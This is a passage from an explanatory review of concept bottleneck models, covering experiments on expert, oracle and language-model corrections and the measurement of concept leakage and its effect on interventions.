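The main part of *Measuring What Matters* varies the corrector. Its task is to tell two kinds of fictional robot apart, Glorps and Drents, from images of 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers wrote the labeling rule themselves, so they know which concepts matter. In one version, a robot's score is

5 × (closed mouth) + 8 × (pointy feet) − 5 × (knees) + 2,

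where each bracket is 1 if the robot has the feature and 0 if not. A robot with a positive score is almost certainly a Glorp, and one with a negative score a Drent. Only the combination of open mouth, flat feet and knees gives a negative score (−3), so one robot in eight is a Drent. A program that always answers "Glorp" is right 87.5% of the time.

The model predicts seven concepts, including these three, and passes them to a linear predictor. For each robot, the researchers compute the probability that correcting a concept would change the answer, and request a correction only if that probability exceeds 20%. In the toy knee model, it would be 0.8 for the narrowing and 0.1 for the spur. The corrections come from an oracle, from a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time, or from a language model that looks at the robot. The table gives the average accuracy over four runs, with standard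 errors between 0.1 and 1.3 points.

| Corrector | No correction | At most one concept | At most three | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 83.9% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| Simulated expert | 83.9% | 89.8% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
| Language model | 83.9% | 84.7% | 85.1% | 87.5% |

A single perfect correction removed about 70% of the errors. The simulated expert's correction removed a little over a third, and the language model's about 5%. Before correction, the concept bottleneck model did worse than a program that always answers "Glorp", and it never did better than that program with the language model's corrections.

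The simulated expert gained almost nothing from further corrections because her own errors limited accuracy. Suppose she supplied all three relevant concepts for every robot, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, and the eight combinations were equally common. For a Drent, all three of her answers must be right, which happens 0.8³ = 51% of the time. She does much better on Glorps, because most mistakes leave the score positive. Overall, she would be right 87.8% of the time, barely better than always answering "Glorp". The reported 90.6% is somewhat higher, probably because the researchers consulted her only where a correction was likely to matter.

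The researchers traced the language model's failure to one concept, the robots' knees. This experiment used a different labeling rule, under which the two kinds of robot are equally common and no single concept decides the answer. The bottleneck model's accuracy started at 84.5%. After at most one correction, it was 88.6% with the simulated expert and 83.9% with the language model. The language model was right about the knees for only 50% of the robots, which is chance level. When the researchers replaced only its answers about the knees with the expert's, accuracy rose to 88.5%. When they replaced the expert's answers about the knees with the language model's, accuracy with the expert's corrections fell to 84.0%. Swapping any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

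The corrector was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, and it saw the robots at a higher resolution than the bottleneck model did. A stronger model might well recognise the knees. But the experiment shows a problem for any rule that selects uncertain concepts for correction. Concepts that are hard for the detector are often hard for the corrector too, so a good rule may send the expert the questions they are worst at. Tests with an oracle don't reveal this problem, because an oracle answers every question correctly.

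Even perfect corrections can lower accuracy if the concepts are poor. When a language model wrote the concept list for the robots under the sparse three-concept rule, making at most one perfect correction per robot lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 57.6%. To find out why, the researchers repeated such interventions under the balanced rule, but entered the concept values that the model already predicted, rounded to present or absent. No concept changed, yet accuracy on the affected robots fell by 7.8 points, the same as with the true values. The drop came from replacing the model's continuous scores with the 5th or 95th percentile of the training scores, as Koh and colleagues had done for logits. With hand-labeled concepts, the same control did not change accuracy, while entering the true values raised it by 25.4 points.

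Results on two real datasets were similar. Derm7pt contains images of skin lesions that clinicians labeled with seven concepts. Correcting all seven raised a bottleneck model's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. For a model whose concept scores came from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, correcting up to two or up to five concepts lowered accuracy from 69.7% to around 60%. Accuracy recovered to 68.8% only when all seven were corrected. On the 25 bird species, correcting every concept in the CLIP-based model lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5%.

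Global edits can make local ones less useful, as an earlier version of the benchmark shows. The researchers set the weight on "knees" to zero, as a developer might after noticing that the detector was right only about half the time. Accuracy on the training data rose only from 88% to 88.1%. But with up to three perfect corrections, the original model had beaten a neural network trained directly from image to answer by 10.2 points, while the edited model ended 0.3 points below that network. After the edit, an expert's answer about the knees could no longer affect the prediction.

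The same version measures whether correction is worth the effort. The task is to decide whether images of Sudoku boards follow the rules, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. The model decides the boards it is confident about and passes the rest to a person, who can verify individual concepts. The net figure is the share of boards the model decides minus the share of concepts that people check. With small, blurry images, an ordinary bottleneck model decided 44% of the boards without help. Unlimited checking raised this to 45%, but the net figure fell to −10.5% because the checks took far more work than they saved.

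### When people make the corrections

Simulated experts answer every question they receive, whereas real users first have to notice that something is wrong. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with a total of 705 participants after exclusions. They describe the earlier evidence as thin; one study of bottleneck models had 13 participants per condition and used the card game Blackjack.

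In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model's six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request", required interpretation. In the second, 342 people classified photographs of sparrows as one of two species, and the concepts were plainly visible features, such as "striped chest". Because the bird dataset labels concepts by species rather than by photograph, Bogani and colleagues chose photographs that clearly showed all six concepts and checked the labels by hand.

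Each person classified ten items, which the researchers chose so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. They randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions: no help, the model's answer only, the answer with the six detected concepts, or the answer with concepts that the participant could switch on and off to see how the answer changed. Participants received no feedback during the task on whether their decisions were right.

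| Condition | Emails, correct decisions | Sparrows, correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People who could edit the concepts did better than people with no help in both studies. They did not do significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer, or than people who saw the concepts but could not change them. They reached 83%, only slightly above the 80% that the model reached alone.

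In each study, about a third of the participants who could edit concepts never changed one, and the averages include them. Leaving them out made no difference to the email results. For the sparrows, excluding them raised accuracy to 86%, compared with 79% with the answer alone, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose to edit may have been more motivated, but they doubt that this explains everything, since the same exclusion made no difference for the emails.

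Participants changed concepts that the model had wrong more often than those it had right, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones for the emails, and 33% and 5% for the sparrows. Because most concepts are right, even a low rate of changing right ones adds up. If one concept in ten were wrong, participants would have changed about two wrong concepts and eight right ones out of every 100 in the email study, and about three and five in the sparrow study. Some of the changes to right concepts may have been experiments, since the interface encourages people to try alternatives. Unlike the participants, an oracle only enters true values.

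Participants classified sparrows correctly 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. For the emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. The changes were not randomly assigned, so the sparrow result may partly reflect which birds were edited and who edited them. Still, it fits the researchers' conclusion that editing helps most when users are unsure of the answer but can easily judge the concepts. Koh and colleagues had argued for intervention on the same grounds.

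On the sparrow task, most of the benefit came from items the model got right. People decided correctly on those 74% of the time without help and 89% with editable concepts. On items the model got wrong, people who used the editing feature were correct 65% of the time. They also rated the model lower than the answer-only group did on one of eight questions about trust, whether it could do the task better than a novice, perhaps because they saw errors in the concepts they inspected.

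### Reusing corrections and deciding when to ask

If users correct so few concepts, a system should make the most of each correction. To do this, Steinmann and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck memory model (CB2M), which stores the encoder's representations of inputs on which the bottleneck made mistakes and links them to any corrections people made. If a new input is close enough to a stored mistake, the system applies the linked correction without asking anyone. If there is no correction yet, it can flag the input as a likely mistake and request one.

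This falls between a local and a global edit. The weights of g and f stay the same, but one correction changes the answers to a neighbourhood of inputs, including future ones. Deleting the entry undoes the edit. The distance threshold controls the balance between generality and locality. If it is too strict, the memory acts only on near-duplicates, and if it is too loose, it overwrites the encoder's correct concept predictions. The memory also repeats the expert's mistakes.

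Species-level labels especially distort tests that copy concept values from one image to another. If every crow has the same concept values, copying them all from one crow to another is guaranteed to be correct. This makes copying look more reliable than it would be on knee X-rays, where two similar images can differ in the one finding that matters.

A memory helps with repeated mistakes, but the system still has to decide when a person's answer is better than its own. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, build this decision into training. They use learning to defer, in which a model learns to hand a case to a human when the human is more likely to be right. They apply this to each concept as well as to the final answer, and they drop the assumption that the expert is always correct.

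For a single concept, whichever of the encoder and the expert is more likely to be right should decide. If the encoder gives a bone spur a well-calibrated score of 0.95, it will be right 95% of the time, so an expert who is right 80% of the time should not overrule it, but she should if the score is 0.55. The uncertainty rule would also select the second case first, but it ignores the expert's accuracy. For the robots' knees, where both the detector and the language model were guessing, it would keep requesting the language model's answers, whereas a system that had learned the language model's accuracy would have no reason to prefer them.

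To learn when to defer to an expert, the model needs that expert's own answers during training, in addition to the true concept labels. It learns about that particular expert, so a hospital that trained it on one radiologist's readings could not assume that it would defer to another at the right moments. Pugnana and colleagues report that their models predict well but hand more decisions to people.

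## How soft concepts carry extra information

Entering true concept values slightly raised the error of the knee model that Koh and colleagues trained with a weak concept loss, even though true values should not make a bottleneck model worse. The usual explanation is concept leakage, in which a concept score carries information about the answer, or about other concepts, beyond the concept it stands for. This can happen even when the model gets every concept right.

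### An example with two coins

Two fair coin tosses set the values of a concept c and a factor u. The factor u is visible in the image but missing from the concept list. The answer y is 1 only when c and u are both 1. Suppose the encoder scores c as follows.

| c | u | Answer y | Score for c | Concept, read at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | absent |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | present |
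| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | present |

Concept accuracy is 100%, and a label predictor that answers 1 whenever the score exceeds 0.75 is also always right. Someone who knew only the true value of c could be right at most 50% + 25% = 75% of the time. She would know that y is 0 when c is 0, but she would have to guess when c is 1 and would be wrong half the time. The remaining 25 points come from u, which the model encodes in the difference between scores of 0.6 and 0.9.

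Neither score is a calibrated probability, because the encoder always identifies c correctly and should therefore give it the same probability in both cases. A user who replaced either score with 1 would erase the difference that the label predictor relies on.

Entropy, written H, puts a number on the extra information. It measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Once c is known, y is certain half the time and a coin toss the other half, so H(y | c) = 0.5 bit. Once the score is known as well, nothing is left to guess. The leakage is the difference, the conditional mutual information between the answer and the score given the true concept:

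I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c) = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bit.

The encoder computes the score ĉ from the image x, so given the concepts c, the score cannot add more information about the answer y than the image does: I(y; ĉ | c) ≤ I(y; x | c). The right-hand side should be near zero when the concept set is complete, so this kind of leakage requires an incomplete set.

### One concept at a time on knee X-rays

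Two papers from 2021 showed that trained models behave like the coin example. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee dataset with only one concept in the bottleneck, repeating this for each of the ten concepts. They compared each model with a "concept oracle", a label predictor that receives the true value of the same concept. If the bottleneck works as intended, the model should do no better than the oracle. The table shows the error (RMSE) on the knee grade. The averages in the second column come from the ten results in their paper.

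| Model | One concept, average error | One concept, lowest and highest error | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.69 | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model was almost as accurate with one concept as with all ten, and it hardly mattered which concept it had. The choice matters much more when predicting from true concept values, where the error is 0.59 with some single findings and 0.80 with others. The joint model was evidently passing a general estimate of severity through a unit labeled as one finding.

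Margeloiu and colleagues used the same concept loss weight as Koh and colleagues, λ = 1, and acknowledge that the result depends on it. The one-concept setting probably exaggerates the effect. The concept loss is a sum over concepts, so with one concept instead of ten, the same λ produces a much smaller penalty relative to the task loss.

They describe the sequential and independent models as close to the oracle. This is a little generous for the sequential model, which beat the oracle on nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other, with results varying by less than 0.01 between random starts. Some of that gap may be harmless, because the oracle gets a radiologist's coarse reading, while the encoder outputs a continuous value that may track the true state of the knee more finely.

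On the bird dataset, Margeloiu and colleagues measured how much each concept contributed to each species prediction and compared these contributions with those in a predictor using true concepts. The agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. They also traced concepts back to pixels and found that predictions of "wing pattern" used pixels from across the whole bird, in both independent and joint models. They warn that these tracing methods may not suit bottleneck models.

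### Concepts that never occur

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that an encoder leaks even when trained without any information about the task, although Margeloiu and colleagues blamed leakage on joint training.

One experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and asked whether a digit was odd or even. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the training and test images included no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were therefore absent from every image, and their true values gave no information about the answer. Odd and even digits were equally common, so a predictor using the true concepts could only reach 50% accuracy, but a sequentially trained bottleneck reached 69%.

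The encoder always predicted "no", but its scores varied. A classifier's score depends on how far an input lies from its decision boundary, so the scores ordered the images along some direction. That order roughly followed the direction in which the images varied most (a correlation of −0.72 for "is a 4" and −0.67 for "is a 5"). A classifier given only an image's position along the direction of greatest variation predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy, so the label predictor only had to learn how the scores related to odd and even digits.

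Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) ran similar tests in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* and added a comparison with hard scores, obtained by rounding each prediction to 0 or 1. They predicted labels with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the three most similar training examples, so their check for usable information did not depend on whether a second network had trained properly.

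| Test | Best possible from true concepts | Soft scores | Hard scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane, concept unrelated to the answer | 50% | 85.6% | 49.5% |
| Points in a plane, concept never present | 50% | 98.1% | 47.4% |
| Odd or even digits, both concept digits removed | 50% | 67.3% | 50.5% |
| Odd or even digits, nothing removed | about 60% | 64.2% | 59.6% |

The last ceiling is about 60% accuracy, because the concepts determine parity for only two of the ten digits and the other eight are split evenly between odd and even. Models using hard concept scores reached this ceiling but did not exceed it.

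Mahinpei and colleagues also tested an incomplete concept set with joint training. They generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two were present, and put only two of them in the bottleneck. Those two determine the answer when they agree, but when they disagree it depends on the missing third, so the best possible accuracy from the two alone is 75%. The paper mistakenly gives about 83%, but its own network trained on the two true concepts got 75%. The joint bottleneck exceeded 90% at every λ of 0.1 or less.

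The two scores contained information about the missing concept. Mahinpei and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A pure score for one concept should have an AUC of 0.5 for an unrelated concept, but each score predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. When all three concepts were in the bottleneck, the scores still predicted each other's concepts with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, so leakage can occur even when no concept is missing. Adding an unlabeled unit did not help either, because the unit did not consistently represent the missing concept.

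### Training schemes and types of score

These experiments separate two conditions for leakage. The scores must contain extra information, and the label predictor must have learned to use it.

In joint training, the concept scores reflect where each input lies relative to the decision boundaries, and the task loss also rewards the encoder for adding other information that helps predict the label. Sequential training removes that reward, but the scores still reflect the input's position, and the label predictor learns from them. An independent model has the same encoder as a sequential one, so its scores contain the same information, but its label predictor never learned what the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 means. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that concept bottleneck models may work as intended only when trained independently.

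In joint training, concept scores take on extra information because the concept set is incomplete. If the concepts already determined the label, the extra information would not improve the label predictions. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, name an insufficient concept set as one of two causes of this leakage. They describe a tradeoff in which training the label predictor on concept probabilities improves its predictions but corrupts the concept predictions and makes interventions less effective.

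The form of the score also affects how much extra information it carries. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' synthetic tests, with three mutually exclusive concepts, the true concepts predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. A sequential bottleneck with unbounded scores reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the input directly. Applying a sigmoid to the scores lowered the bottleneck's accuracy to 89.5%, because the sigmoid distorts the layout of the data and makes it harder for the label predictor to recover. The concepts and the data were the same in both cases, so the accuracy of a soft bottleneck is a poor measure of how well its concepts explain the answer.

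### Whether hard concepts leak

Papers disagree about whether hard concepts leak information. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, write that hard concepts leak significantly more than soft ones, citing Mahinpei and colleagues. Lockhart and colleagues hold that only soft scores leak and that rounding them prevents leakage completely. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, say that hard models leak through irrelevant concepts, also citing Mahinpei and colleagues.

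The experiment behind these citations used images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the task was to predict whether each digit was even. Mahinpei and colleagues defined meaningless concepts by drawing random planes through the space of pixel values. Each concept was true for the images on one side of its plane. They then predicted the answer either from the concepts' true 0-or-1 labels ("hard") or from a trained encoder's scores for them ("soft").

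| Random concepts | Accuracy from hard labels | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft scores did better at every count, and the gap grew from 3 points to 14. The survey has the result backwards.

Sun and colleagues are right that meaningless hard concepts can predict the answer, because a long list of arbitrary facts about an image narrows down what the image is. But the hard column shows no leakage as defined here, since it contains true labels, with no encoder involved, and a true label cannot carry information beyond itself. The result is a problem for anyone who reads high accuracy as a sign that the concepts are relevant. That problem comes from the choice of concepts, so rounding the scores cannot fix it.

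Hard predictions can still leak in the strict sense, through mistakes. Suppose the encoder in the coin example outputs 1 when both coins are 1 and 0 otherwise. Its output then equals the answer, so task accuracy is 100%, and the leakage is 0.5 bit as before. But it calls c absent whenever u is 0, which lowers concept accuracy from 100% to 75%. A hard model that predicts every concept correctly has zero leakage, because its predictions equal the true values. Hard predictions can therefore leak only to the extent that they are wrong. Concept accuracy reveals those mistakes, but it never reveals leakage through soft scores. With a long list of concepts, however, a few mistakes per image are easy to overlook.

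In Lockhart and colleagues' tests, nothing made the encoder's mistakes correlate with the answer, and the hard models stayed at chance. Their claim that hard concepts completely prevent leakage fits those tests but does not hold in general. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the general case, reporting that hard concepts still leak, but less than soft ones.

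### Why soft scores are still wanted

Rounding also discards the encoder's uncertainty. The scores for a faint shadow that might be a bone spur and for an unmistakable spur both become 1. The rule that selects the least certain concepts for the expert to check also needs soft scores.

Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the answer is 0 when it is impossible to tell whether the concept is present, and 1 when it is clear. Accuracy was 51.9% with hard scores and 99.7% with soft scores. Averaging the rounded outputs of many runs, with random parts of the network switched off each time, gave 95.2%. The same method stayed at chance on the tests with unrelated and absent concepts, so a model can sometimes keep the useful information in soft scores without the leakage.

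Mahinpei and colleagues give another reason to keep soft scores during development. If soft scores predict the answer much better than hard ones, the concept list probably lacks something the task needs, and experts can look for it.

### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure is surplus accuracy, which Margeloiu and colleagues' comparison with the oracle already used informally. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

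Λ = max(accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best possible predictor from true concepts, 0).

In the coin example, the gap is 25 points. Nobody knows the best possible predictor for real data, so researchers train a classifier on the true concepts and use its accuracy as the ceiling. A poorly trained classifier sets the ceiling too low and makes a model without leakage look leaky. Kalampalikis and colleagues make an exception for models with a side channel, a path to the answer that skips the concepts, because these can legitimately beat the ceiling.

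Conditional mutual information, I(y; ĉ | c), measures leakage by comparing uncertainty instead of accuracy. Makonnen and colleagues estimate it with two classifiers, one that predicts the answer y from the true concepts c and another that also uses the model's concept scores ĉ. They rescale each classifier's confidence to match how often it is right, then compute its average log loss, which is large when it gives the right answer a low probability. This loss estimates the remaining uncertainty about the answer, so the leakage is the first classifier's loss minus the second's.

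Makonnen and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information went into the scores, with 50 or 200 concepts and 500 to 10,000 examples. In nearly every setting, the estimate fell as they reduced the extra information, most reliably with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. Some estimates were negative, though the true quantity cannot be, which they attribute to noise and the implementation. The method subtracts one uncertainty estimate from another, and an imperfect classifier overstates both, so the error can be positive or negative. They leave tests on real datasets for future work.

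Two further scores look at concepts individually. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) takes them from earlier work and applies them to models that handle more than one type of input. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) asks how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does, as a share of the answer's entropy:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

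Interconcept leakage (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ))).

In the coin example, the answer has an entropy of 0.81 bit. The score provides all of that information and the true concept provides 0.31 bit, so CTL is (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81 = 0.62. Both formulas use the entropy or mutual information of a score, and for continuous scores the estimate depends on choices such as how finely one divides their range.

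Variations on the coin example show where the measures disagree. In the last row, c is again a fair coin, half the images are too blurred to show it, and the answer is 1 when the image is clear. The encoder outputs a calibrated 0.5 for every blurred image and 0 or 1 for the rest.

| Case | Concept accuracy | Surplus accuracy | I(y; ĉ \| c) | CTL for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin example | 100% | 25 points | 0.5 bit | 0.62 |
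| Same scores for c, but u is also a listed concept | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| The score for c copies u and ignores c | 50% | 0 | 0.5 bit | 0 |
| Hard score that equals the answer | 75% | 25 points | 0.5 bit | 0.62 |
| Honest doubt about blurred images | 75% | 50 points | 1 bit | 1 |

When u is added to the list, the true concepts determine the answer, so surplus accuracy and conditional mutual information are both zero. The score for c still contains information about u, which CTL and ICL detect (ICL is 0.41). The same is probably true of the bird dataset. If its species-level labels identify the species, surplus accuracy and conditional mutual information are zero for any model, however badly its scores mix concepts.

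If the score for c copies u, it contains no information about c. CTL is still zero, because u happens to reveal as much about the answer as c does. CTL compares only the amount of information, so a score can lose information about its concept and gain other information without changing CTL. Conditional mutual information does detect this.

The score in the last row is exactly what a well-calibrated encoder should output, but all the measures count it as severe leakage because they compare it with a true label that contains no uncertainty. A high value on real data may therefore reflect both leaked information and legitimate uncertainty, and none of these measures can separate the two.

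These measures also describe the scores more than the model's use of them. Conditional mutual information is the same for a sequential and an independent model that share an encoder, although only the sequential model's label predictor was trained on that encoder's scores. *Measuring What Matters* has a more basic problem, because it reports the average CTL and ICL of four designs from a single training run each.

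| Design | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (a vector for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck (a distribution for each concept) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The two designs with richer concept representations leaked more than the ordinary one, which fits the idea that a bottleneck with more capacity can carry more information beyond the concepts. The energy-based design predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so its concept scores don't need to carry extra information, and this is the only reason its leakage result looks nearly perfect.

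## Why leakage makes corrections fail

In the coin example, the encoder's score for a present concept c is 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the unlisted factor u. The label predictor answers 1 only when the score exceeds 0.75, so the model is always right. Suppose an expert checks c on every image and enters 0 for absent and 1 for present. She agrees with the encoder every time, but her 1 replaces both the 0.6 and the 0.9, so the model now answers 1 whenever c is present. That answer is wrong for the quarter of images where c is present and u is 0, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

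Choosing another number for "present" would not help. Any value above 0.75 gives a wrong answer when u is 0, and any lower value gives a wrong answer when u is 1. Only a value that depends on u would keep the model's answers correct, but the expert has nowhere to enter u.

The expert could avoid this damage by leaving alone every concept she agrees with, but leakage can also spoil the correction of a real mistake. For example, in a blurred image where c is present and u is 0, the encoder might miss c and score it 0.2. The model's answer, 0, is right. When the expert correctly changes c to "present", the answer becomes wrong.

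*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts do not cover, so the model may learn to store that information in the score for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the model's estimate of the spread as well.

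### Deleted information and misread values

After the expert has replaced every concept, the answer is f(c) and the image no longer affects it. Let A be the model's accuracy before any correction, B its accuracy after full correction, and R the best accuracy that any predictor could reach from the true concepts. The loss from correction is

A − B = (A − R) + (R − B).

The term A − R, the surplus accuracy defined earlier, is positive when leaked information helps the model more than the encoder's mistakes hurt it. Since B can never exceed R, a model with surplus accuracy must lose at least that much under full correction, whichever numbers stand for "present" and "absent". The term R − B measures how badly the label predictor f handles true concept values. Because f learned from the encoder's scores, a correction may give it numbers it never received in training.

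| Model | A, no correction | R, best from true concepts | B, full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin example | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Coin example with u on the concept list, but f still uses only the score for c | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Joint bottleneck on animal photographs | 76.3% | 76.4% | 69.6% |

In the original coin example, the whole loss comes from deleted information. If u is on the concept list, the true concepts determine the answer, but f may still ignore u because the score for c is already enough to predict the answer. Entering the true value of u then changes nothing, and the model loses the 25 points because f treats every 1 as it treated 0.9.

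Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) report the animal result in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. They used AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 animal species with 85 attributes, and gave the model only nine of the attributes, including "stripes", "flippers" and "solitary". They estimated R by training a small network on the true attributes. A and R are almost equal, so nearly all of the 6.7-point loss comes from how f handles true values. Some of that loss may simply be due to f being a single linear layer, while the network used for R has several layers.

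Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with a weak concept loss, and its error rose slightly when they entered the true concepts. The error probably rose because f had learned to use the scores as something other than the ten named findings. Information deleted by the correction cannot be the main reason, because Margeloiu and colleagues predicted the grade far more accurately from the ten true concepts than a joint model did. The correction therefore gave f better information.

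Leakage seems especially likely to make corrections fail in joint models that pass logits to f. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that such models became less accurate as they corrected more concepts, both on the animal dataset and on the bird dataset with only 22 of its 112 attributes. An independent model doesn't have this problem if its training succeeds, because f learns from true concept values and R − B is close to zero.

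### Partial corrections and related concepts

A partial correction can fail even when no score leaks. Suppose c and u are both on the concept list, and the encoder scores every present concept 0.6 and every absent one 0.1. The correct answer is 1 only when both are present, and the label predictor f answers 1 when the two scores add up to more than 1.05. If only c is present, correcting its score to 1 raises the sum from 0.7 to 1.1, so f's answer changes from 0, which was right, to 1, which is wrong.

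| c | u | Right answer | Total before correction | Total with only c corrected | Total with both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 |

The model is always right before correction and after full correction. With only c corrected, the total in the third row passes the threshold and accuracy drops to 75%. The predictor learned to combine two encoder scores and happens to work on two true values, but it fails when given one of each. Accuracy that drops and then recovers as more concepts are corrected fits this explanation. In the animal experiment, a post-hoc bottleneck's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.3% after correction of a fifth of its concept groups, then rose to 73.8% after correction of all of them. The CLIP-based skin-lesion model in *Measuring What Matters* also lost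 accuracy under partial correction and nearly recovered under full correction.

A correction may also do too little because it leaves related concepts unchanged. In the toy knee model, an artefact could raise the scores for both the spur and the narrowing to 0.9 in a healthy knee, giving a total of 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 2.5. If the radiologist sets the spur to 0, the total falls to 0.7, but the answer is still "severe" because the artefact still affects the narrowing score. Leakage between concepts makes this worse, since the narrowing score may also contain the encoder's old estimate of the spur.

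The evidence for this last cause is weaker. Shin and colleagues found that some sets of corrections fix an answer easily and others don't fix it at all. Sinha and Zhang blame spuriously learned relationships among concepts, but the sets could also differ because f gives some concepts more weight than others. Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues introduced in 2024, shift related concepts after each correction. In Hoffmann and colleagues' tests, they gained more from correction than an ordinary bottleneck did, which indirectly supports Sinha and Zhang's explanation.

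### Predicting failure from leakage scores

If leakage causes these failures, a measure of leakage should predict them. Parisini and colleagues proposed two scores, CTL for extra information about the answer and ICL for extra information about other concepts, and tested whether they predict how models respond to correction. They measured failure as R − B, estimating R by training a separate label predictor of the same kind on the true concepts.

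They first compared pairs of models that had similar accuracy before correction. On 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects, they trained two joint models that predicted every concept and every answer correctly. The models differed only in the weight on the concept loss, which was 0.1 in one and 0.01 in the other. After full correction, the first model was still always right, while the second was right only about a third of the time. In another pair, the weight was the same, but one model passed probabilities to f and the other passed logits. Both predicted about 99% of concepts and answers correctly, but full correction lowered the logit model's accuracy by 30 points and left the other's unchanged. Using CTL and ICL together, they correctly identified the leakier model in every pair.

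They then trained at least 60 joint models for each of eight settings, using either probabilities or logits as concept scores and a wide range of concept loss weights. Six settings used three synthetic datasets, each in one version with weakly related concepts and one with strongly related concepts. TabularToy has three concepts and a yes-or-no answer, dSprites has five concepts describing simple shapes, and 3dshapes has six concepts. The other two settings used the bird dataset and HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion images with 18 concepts. The HAM10K task is to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. The table shows the correlation between each score and R − B across models, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.

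| Setting | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, weakly related | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongly related | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, weakly related | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, strongly related | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
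| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The oracle impurity score (OIS), an older measure, trains a small network for every pair of concepts to predict one concept's true label from the other concept's score, and measures how much better this works than predicting from the other concept's true label. It doesn't measure leaked information about the answer. It was also above zero for hard models, which should score zero, and it changed considerably when Parisini and colleagues recomputed it for the same model.

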